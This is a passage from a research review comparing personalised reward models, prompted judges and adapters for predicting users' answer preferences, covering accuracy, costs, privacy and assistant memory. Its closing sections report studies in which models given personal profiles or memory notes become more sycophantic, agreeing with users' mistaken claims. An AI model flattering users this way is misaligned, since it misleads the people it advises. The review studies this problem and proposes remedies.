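| The most similar past choice | 54.4 | 55.8 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| The 3 most similar | 56.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 63.1 |
| The 5 most similar | 56.5 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| A plain summary | 57.0 | 57.8 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 57.2 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| EpiPersona's description | 59.4 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 65.0 |

Retrieving a person's similar past choices did not clearly improve accuracy. On Arena, both judges were almost five points less accurate with only the most similar choice than with no information about the person, perhaps because they relied too heavily on one example. With five similar choices, they were about as accurate as with no information, or slightly less. Summaries did a little better on PRISM, where a plain summary raised the Llama judge's accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 0.3 for five similar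 choices. Neither summaries nor similar choices improved accuracy on Arena.

The history and the test questions never came from the same conversation. This prevents a judge from finding the answer in a near-copy of the test question, but it also removes the records that similarity search would rank highest. In everyday use, an assistant could draw on a choice the person made a few minutes earlier. The study also didn't include randomly chosen examples, so it's unclear whether the weak results come from selecting examples by similarity or from using examples at all.

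EpiPersona's method did best in all four columns, but it had the advantage of being trained on other users' choices, while the retrieval and summary methods relied on prompting alone. A second version of the method, which scores answers directly, allows a fairer comparison with a pooled reward model, trained on everyone's choices together. On PRISM, this version led the pooled model by 3.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter base model and by 1.4 points, which is within the margins of error, with an 8-billion-parameter one.

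### Reading the margins of error

Most of the Arena results overlap, given margins of about 4 points. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. Because they judged the same pairs, a better way to compare two methods is to count only the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose two methods disagree on 40 of Arena's 284 test pairs, and the first is right on 25 of them and the second on 15. The first leads by 3.5 points, but if the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen by luck about 15% of the time.

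The Arena margins are probably also too narrow. A margin of 4 points fits 568 independent judgements, exactly twice the number of test pairs, so the researchers seem to have counted each pair once in each order. Two verdicts on the same pair aren't independent, so the true margin is between 4 and 6 points. On PRISM, many test pairs share a conversation or an answer, which has a similar effect.

### Examples chosen because they help

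Ryan and colleagues tested the parts of SynthesizeMe separately, including its demonstrations, which it doesn't select by similarity.

| Method | Arena: Llama 8B | Arena: Llama 70B | PRISM: Llama 8B | PRISM: Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic judge | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demonstrations only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Persona and demonstrations | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
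| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with persona | 67.3% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

With the 70B model, demonstrations raised accuracy by 5.3 points on Arena and 3.4 on PRISM, while personas alone lowered it. With the 8B model on Arena, personas did better than demonstrations. Perhaps a weaker judge is worse at inferring a person's tastes from raw choices and needs them described. The instructions for writing personas also affected accuracy. When the 8B model used the instructions optimised for the 70B model, personas alone reached 59.2% on Arena.

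The 70B model's Arena predictions also improved by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice, up to 15. PRISM showed no similar trend. Ryan and colleagues think this is because longer PRISM records mostly contain more choices from the same few conversations.

All of these gains are small compared with the lead of the pooled reward model, which beat the best prompted judge by 6 to 10 points in these four columns. The reward model had already learned what these users generally liked, and adding a persona changed its accuracy by about one point or less, sometimes for the worse.

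### Why generic judges differ between studies

Ryan and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B had an accuracy of 56.7% on Arena as a generic judge, while *EpiPersona* reports 64.2%. With SynthesizeMe, the same model's accuracy was 62.0% in Ryan and colleagues' paper and 64.4% in *EpiPersona*. SynthesizeMe's gain over the generic judge was therefore 5.3 points in the first paper but 0.2 in the second, mainly because *EpiPersona*'s baseline was higher.

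The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. Ryan and colleagues told even their generic judge to make one to three guesses about the person's preferences. The judge had nothing to base these guesses on, so they could easily have misled it. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because in *P-GenRM*, Zhang and colleagues measured 57.0% accuracy for the similar Llama 3.1 70B with a plain prompt.

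The choice of model matters too. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 68.1% on Arena as a generic judge, about the same as the 8B pooled model, and adding SynthesizeMe lowered its accuracy to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained the model on the published Arena votes. SynthesizeMe's benefit was small but more consistent on PRISM. The seven generic judges they tested there, from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, scored between 55% and 57%, and SynthesizeMe improved all seven by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

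### Why the pooled model scores 68% in one study and 54% in another

The pooled model's results differ even more, although all three studies report them for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Study | Training data | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 23,025 Arena and 43,532 PRISM entries | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| *P-GenRM* | The unfiltered datasets | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| *EpiPersona* | At most 305 Arena and 6,369 PRISM pairs | 54.1% | 57.1% |

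The amount of training data is the most likely cause, since *EpiPersona*'s model had only about 1% as many Arena pairs as Ryan and colleagues' model. Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a few weights for each person, also scored lower in *EpiPersona*, where its accuracy on PRISM was 57.1%, compared with 64.8% in Cai and colleagues' test. In both tests, it was within one percentage point of the pooled model.

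Ryan and colleagues' pooled model may have had another advantage. Its training data included the test users' earlier choices and left out only their target pairs. If the data also included pairs that the filter had removed from the test conversations, the model could have learned from some of the same PRISM answers it was tested on. Such overlap can't explain its result on Arena, where each conversation has only one vote.

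*EpiPersona* also gives exactly the same accuracies and margins for GPO and VPL as Ryan and colleagues, so Zhang and colleagues probably took them from the earlier paper. *EpiPersona* may therefore be comparing models trained by two different teams when it shows VPL slightly ahead of the pooled model.

### A personalised model that beats the pooled one

*P-GenRM*, which writes scoring rules for each new prompt, has the strongest results of the three studies. The table gives its accuracy and that of several alternatives, all using an 8-billion-parameter model.

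| Method | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Generic judge | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Past choices picked at random | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| P-GenRM's procedure, by prompting only | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaged over 16 attempts and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

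Randomly chosen history raised accuracy on PRISM by 4.2 points, while similar examples in *EpiPersona* raised it by less than one point. This doesn't mean that random examples are better, because the 8B judge given random history started from a much lower baseline. The examples brought it only to about the level that the larger judges reached without any.

The basic version of P-GenRM led the pooled model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. The study reports standard errors over five runs of about 2 points on Arena and 0.6 on PRISM. A 95% margin is more than twice the standard error, so these leads are less certain than they might seem from the published figures. The averaged version's leads of 8.7 and 4.8 points are more convincing.

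Two further results suggest that P-GenRM learns something about the person. When Zhang and colleagues scored answers using only the histories of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. The PRISM figure is well below the pooled model's, so other people's histories may have misled P-GenRM. If so, the drop overstates how much a person's own history helps.

The other result concerns people with less common tastes. When Zhang and colleagues gave equal weight to each of the 50 groups into which P-GenRM sorts users, the accuracy of a 70B pooled model on PRISM fell from 63.4% to 60.6%, while P-GenRM's hardly changed, from 65.3% to 65.2%. A personal model should have this advantage, since a pooled one mostly learns the tastes of the largest groups. But the groups came from P-GenRM's own descriptions of users, so the comparison may have favoured it.

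A strong model can get close to these results through prompting. With P-GenRM's procedure in its prompt, OpenAI's o3 improved from 64.5% to 69.1% on Arena and from 56.3% to 63.9% on PRISM, which put it slightly above the 8B pooled model on both. The prompt can also include preferences that PRISM participants stated, so the PRISM gain may not come from past choices alone.

### Results when written criteria decide the answer

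Personalized RewardBench tests judges against each user's written criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model Ma and colleagues tested, averaged 74.6% accuracy across three subject areas with no information about the person, and 98.5% when given the user's criteria. Perfect knowledge of the person could therefore add at most about 24 points for this model.

Generic judges do well here partly because many of the criteria, such as practical advice, appeal to almost everyone. The correct answers are also somewhat better in general. Human raters gave them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the incorrect ones.

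Ma and colleagues then gave judges the ten entries from the user's history that best matched the question, which lowered accuracy. They also trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria. Judges given this list regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no history. This favours summaries over raw retrieval, but the judges had not been trained to use histories, and the entries were past questions with explanations of what the user wanted to know, not choices between answers.

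They also trained personalised reward models on Arena data and tested each with and without a profile of the user. The table shows results averaged across the three subject areas.

| Method | Llama 3B: no profile | Llama 3B: profile | Llama 8B: no profile | Llama 8B: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
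| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The 3B model with no profile gave the best result. Profiles helped in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with the 8B model, but in only 5 of 15 with the 3B model. Changing the base model often had a larger effect than adding the profile, so one method's lead of a few points may depend on the base model. Ma and colleagues also had to adapt these methods, which normally learn from several choices by the same person.

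### Retrieval and adapters on LaMP

The two main comparisons of retrieval with per-user adapters seem to conflict. Retrieval did much better than the adapters in Salemi and Zamani's tests, but only slightly better on citations in Tan and colleagues' tests.

The two groups started with very different models. Without any history, Salemi and Zamani's model predicted citations about as well as guessing would, while Tan and colleagues had already trained theirs on the task with other people's data. An adapter added to Salemi and Zamani's model therefore had to learn both the task and the person's tastes from one person's history.

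Later studies often follow Tan and colleagues' design. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* uses the same selection of very active users and gives the retrieval method only one record, found by matching words. In Tan and colleagues' own citation test, one record didn't help but four did, so a one-record limit can make retrieval look weaker than it is. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) varies the number of records and also tests a method that combines retrieval with a written profile, so it can better separate their effects. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) compares retrieval and adapters with randomly chosen examples, a control missing from *EpiPersona*, but it tests writing rather than choosing.

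### What theory says about adapting text or parameters

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, analyse systems that repeatedly choose among ready-made prompts, adapters or combinations of the two. They compare such a system with one that used the best combination from the start, and divide its extra errors into three parts:

extra errors = cost of choosing + cost of a limited set + effect of earlier choices

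Some errors occur because the system uses the wrong option while it is still learning which one is best. Others occur because the best option isn't available, for example when the system can change only its prompt. Lasting effects of earlier choices, such as code that a previous version of an agent left behind, can raise or lower the number of errors. In preference prediction, these effects are zero if the predictions don't affect which pairs the person sees next.

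For a standard learning rule that starts with K equally weighted options and makes T predictions, the expected cost of choosing is at most:

√(T ln K / 2)

The formula applies if the system can check every option after each round. It can here, because once Ana has chosen, the system can check which personas or adapters would have predicted her choice. Suppose a small set has 4 personas, a large set has 1,000 adapters, and the best adapter is right 5 percentage points more often than the best persona.

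| Predictions | 4 personas: choosing + limited set | 1,000 adapters: choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.2 + 0.75 = 3.95 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 26 + 50 = 76 | 59 |

The upper limit on errors is lower for the small set after 15 predictions, but lower for the large set after 1,000. This fits the evidence that adapters need long histories. However, Kim and colleagues warn that comparing upper limits doesn't establish which approach will do better in practice.

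Their experiments didn't involve personal preferences. In one, a language model wrote database queries. The system lost less performance to imperfect choices when it chose only among prompts than when it chose among prompts and adapters together, but it failed more often because the best options weren't in its set. Similarly, a persona method could choose its text well and still predict less accurately than a trained model that can represent more.

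### How consistent people are with themselves

How accurate a method can be depends on whether people would make the same choices again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence on whether they would. In its main study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

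| First choice | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The highest possible accuracy isn't necessarily 68%. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite from a pair with probability p each time. Two independent choices then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

If people choose their favourite 80% of the time in every pair, their repeated choices agree 68% of the time, and a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 80% of the time. Repeated choices would also agree 68% of the time if people were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but then the best possible model would be right only 68% of the time. Any other mixture with the same agreement limits accuracy to somewhere between 68% and 80%. For strong preferences alone,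 the same calculation gives a range of 74% to 85%.

These limits are rough. With 75 comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points. People may also have looked more consistent than they are because they remembered their first choices, or less consistent because they changed their minds.

Neither PRISM nor Arena has a comparable repeat test, so nobody knows the limit for PersonalRewardBench. If that limit is similar, P-GenRM's 75.9% on Arena may be close to the best any method could do. A score of about 75% on Personalized RewardBench leaves much more room for improvement, because fixed criteria determine the right answer and a model given those criteria almost always picks it.

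*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also tested predictions on 291 pairs for which people had a strong preference. A judge that received the person's relevant memories was right 59.6% of the time. A model that weighed 12 features of the answers, such as how relevant the personal details were, was right 72.8% of the time for people who weren't in its training data. It used the same weights for everyone, so its lead came from learning what people in general want from a personalised answer. If the range for strong preferences is right, better predictions could add 1 to 12 points to the 72.8%.

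## Cost, privacy, correction and over-agreement

Prompted judges usually differ in accuracy by only a few points, so a developer may reasonably choose between approaches on other grounds, such as the cost of each judgement, what the system keeps about the person, and what happens when the predictions start to shape the answers.

### What each judgement costs

Suppose a past choice, with its prompt and both answers, takes up 800 tokens, the new pair takes up the same, and a persona summary takes up perhaps 150. A generic judge then processes 800 tokens per judgement, a judge with a summary processes 950, and a judge with five retrieved examples processes 4,800. The difference matters most when a judge scores answers to train another model. Over 100,000 judgements, the examples would add 400 million tokens and the summary 15 million. Running both answer orders would double all these token counts.

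Writing the summary also requires reading 20 past choices, which takes 16,000 tokens. Each judgement then uses 3,850 fewer tokens than it would with five examples, so the summary saves tokens overall from the fifth judgement on. If the system rewrites the summary after every new choice, it needs at least five judgements between updates for a net saving. SynthesizeMe needs many more because it tests so many candidate prompts.

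An adapter adds no tokens, but it takes up storage. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with a query matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a value matrix of 4,096 by 1,024. A rank-8 adapter needs 65,536 numbers for each query matrix, as in the earlier LoRA example, and 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 for each value matrix. The total is:

32 × (65,536 + 40,960) ≈ 3.4 million numbers

At two bytes each, that is 6.8 MB per person, or 6.8 terabytes for a million people. Storing 100 choices with their embeddings takes about 0.6 MB, and LoRe's weights take a few bytes.

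Training an adapter on a token takes roughly twice as much computation as reading it. Three passes over 15 choices of 800 tokens each therefore take about as much computation as reading 72,000 tokens, which is what retrieval adds over 18 judgements. For a frequent user, training an adapter thus takes relatively little computation. Its main drawback is still that 15 choices are too few to train it well.

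### What the system keeps

| | Retrieval | Summary | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored for each person | Past prompts, answers and choices | A short text | 3.4 million numbers |
| Tokens added to each judgement | 4,000 | 150 | 0 |
| What the person can read | Every record | The whole text | Nothing meaningful |
| How to correct a mistake | Change or delete the record | Edit the text | Retrain |
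| How to delete one choice | Delete the record | Rewrite from the remaining choices | Retrain on the remaining choices |

Retrieval exposes the most text because it copies the person's own words into the prompt. If Ana asks about a headache, the closest matches will probably be her other medical questions. If another company runs the judge, that company receives all of those questions.

A summary reveals less of a person's text but may include traits they never stated. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, often asking about coursework or everyday advice. Two models then guessed each student's political views from the conversations. GPT-4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

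One way to limit such disclosures is to restrict what a summary can contain. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a travel-planning assistant either a person's detailed browsing history or a selection from a fixed list of interest categories. Plans based on the categories alone earned 97.2% of the personalisation score of plans based on the full history, as judged by a language model. Plans made without any personal data would presumably earn some points too, so the share of the benefit kept may be smaller. A fixed list can't reveal an unexpected name or address, although a category such as a type of illness would still be sensitive. Categories may also work less well for predicting whether someone wants bad news softened, which needs more detail than choosing a holiday.

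An adapter may still expose the person's chats even though nobody can read it directly, because language models can memorise training text. Someone who had the adapter and the base model could prompt them to complete a sentence from the chats, or check whether they gave a suspected sentence an unusually high probability. The text of 100 choices takes up about 0.3 MB, so a 6.8 MB adapter is large enough to hold much of it. The risk is probably greater when the adapter is trained to reproduce the person's text than when it is trained only to rank two answers. A few LoRe weights can't hold sentences, though they still reveal something about the person's taste.

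### Why deletion gets harder

A retrieval store keeps each choice as a separate record. Once the system deletes a record and its embedding, later prompts can't include that choice, though copies may remain in logs and backups.

A summary combines information from several choices, so it can be hard to tell which of them a sentence came from. "Wants bad news stated plainly" might come from Ana's medical choice, from two other choices or from all three. If she deletes the medical choice, the safest remedy is to write a new summary from the remaining choices, because editing the old one may leave behind a conclusion that only the deleted choice supported. But a system can't do this if it has discarded the original conversations to protect her privacy.

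Training spreads the influence further, because each choice changes the parameters slightly and those changes affect how the model learns from every later choice. Nobody can simply subtract one record at the end. Retraining a single person's adapter without the record is practical, as the arithmetic above shows. But LoRe, EpiPersona and P-GenRM also learn shared parameters from many people's choices. If Ana was one of those people, removing her influence completely would require retraining the shared model.

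### Memory in today's assistants

The main assistants combine stored descriptions with access to past conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on a continually updated summary, saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps. It looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve an answer. Users can correct the summary, delete saved memories and see some of the sources behind an answer, but neither the summary nor the source list is complete. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any other copies. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

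Claude saves short notes by topic as the user chats, and on paid plans it can search past conversations, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Users can read, edit or delete each note. By default, Claude doesn't save notes about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. This limits what a leak could reveal but leaves out useful facts. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can remember for recipes if the user changes this default.

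Deleting a Claude conversation doesn't delete the notes Anthropic's newer memory system made from it, so users have to delete both separately. The older system, still available to some business customers, rewrites one summary every day and leaves out deleted conversations. The newer system updates faster and gives users more control over each note. Microsoft 365 Copilot also keeps saved memories until the user deletes them. Turning memory off only stops Copilot from using them.

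Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can use past chats and connected services such as Gmail and YouTube. Users can turn it off for one chat or regenerate an answer without it. To stop Gemini from using a piece of information from a connected app, they must delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app, because Gemini could retrieve it again from either source.

These controls cover facts and stated preferences. OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe a control for a learned taste, such as a tendency to choose answers that agree with the user.

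### When a good prediction rewards agreement

Suppose Ben asks whether his plan to sell ice cream at a winter market will make money, and it won't. If he has usually chosen answers that praise his ideas, an accurate judge will predict that he will choose praise again. A developer who uses that judge's scores to train Ben's assistant will teach it to praise him. He will then be choosing between answers that all praise him, so his record can't show that he would have preferred a warning. The judge's pairwise accuracy would stay high throughout, as it would for other choices people later regret.

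Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as agreeing with a claim or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or doubt. The researchers found that in Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. This gap of 8.6 points grew to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In the more varied dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected, the overall gap was only 1.5 points, and for those invalid claims people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. These averages can hide individuals who nearly always choose praise, a difference that a personal judge would learn.

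Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of training another model on a judge's scores. They had Claude write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules still rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to follow it and another to follow its opposite.

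| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement from following the values |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The effect was modest, but by the end of training it appeared for all 20 values and was still growing. The researchers had picked those values because they were likely to cause it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process mathematically, showing how a bias in preference data biases the reward, which then changes the model's behaviour. Neither study trained a model using a judge of one person's tastes, so the size of the effect in Ben's case is unknown.

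### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

More direct evidence comes from experiments that add personal context to a prompt. Jain and colleagues gave five models ten requests for advice based on Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the person had done something wrong. The models answered with no personal context, with a student's real conversations, or with a memory profile written from those conversations.

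| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

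For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference. Context length may also matter, because unrelated conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these causes more carefully. They wrote 3,298 messages meant to elicit agreement with particular invented users, then gave them to 14 models with different kinds of context. A one-paragraph profile of the matching user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. Personal conversations without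 a profile raised it by about 2 points. Putting 32,000 tokens of technical conversation between the profile and the question reduced the profile's own effect from 7 points to 3.9.

A third experiment helps explain why condensed notes can do more harm than full conversations. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), simulated users expressed a mistaken belief to an assistant. A model later answered a question where that belief would lead to a wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system.

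Mem0's notes recorded what the user believed but tended to leave out the assistant's corrections. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with a prose summary of similar length that kept both sides, the rate fell to 12.8%. Summaries therefore don't have to cause much over-agreement if they keep the corrections as well as the beliefs. Retrieved preference pairs keep both answers, which may help. But all these experiments tested models that write or choose their own answers, so they don't show how a judge would rank praise against a warning.

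Stricter similarity search is a poor remedy for sycophancy. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the similarity a memory needed before the system would show it to the model. Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter worked largely by removing memories. The failure rates are a weak guide to ordinary use because the researchers selected cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong.

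Personal context can also narrow what a person sees without flattering them. Feng and colleagues found that models often limited their suggestions to a stored preference even when general suggestions would also have suited the request. In Jain and colleagues' study, having the student's history didn't by itself bring political explanations closer to the student's views, but explanations moved up to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model had understood those views very accurately. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that this could create an echo chamber around each user. A system that learns from choices between its own answers could worsen this, because it stops collecting evidence about answers it no longer shows.

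### Keeping taste within shared limits

The usual reply is to have the system follow personal taste only among answers that meet a common standard. In symbols, it picks the answer y with the highest R_u(x, y) among those for which C(x, y) ≥ c, where R_u is the personal score, C is a check that applies to everyone, such as accuracy, and c is the minimum.

| Answer to Ben | Accuracy (C) | Ben's taste (R_u) | Sum |
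|---|---|---|---|
| Praise with no mention of losses | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| A warning with a joke | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |
| A blunt table of costs | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

With a minimum of 0.8, the system picks the warning with a joke, which is accurate and still suits Ben. If it added the two scores instead, it would pick the praise, because a strong enough taste can outweigh any fixed penalty. If the scores also train a model, the minimum has to apply during training too.

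Jain and colleagues similarly argue that a model can adapt its advice to how someone sees themselves and still offer criticism, or recognise someone's political views and still introduce others. The results for GPT 5.1 suggest that personal context need not increase agreement. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that instructions could reduce sycophancy. The best ones, produced by an automated search, were to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. They preserved more of the useful personalisation than an instruction to ignore memories by default did.

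The common standard needs careful wording, since even a rule as harmless-sounding as "be supportive" led Bhattacharjee and colleagues' models to agree more. Applying the standard also requires a separate judge, which can be wrong about, for example, whether a business will fail. On contested moral or political questions, there may be no accurate answer to enforce. For personal advice, Jain and colleagues suggest explaining both sides. Some people would rather read only their own side, so a system that follows this suggestion will sometimes give them an answer it predicts they will like less.
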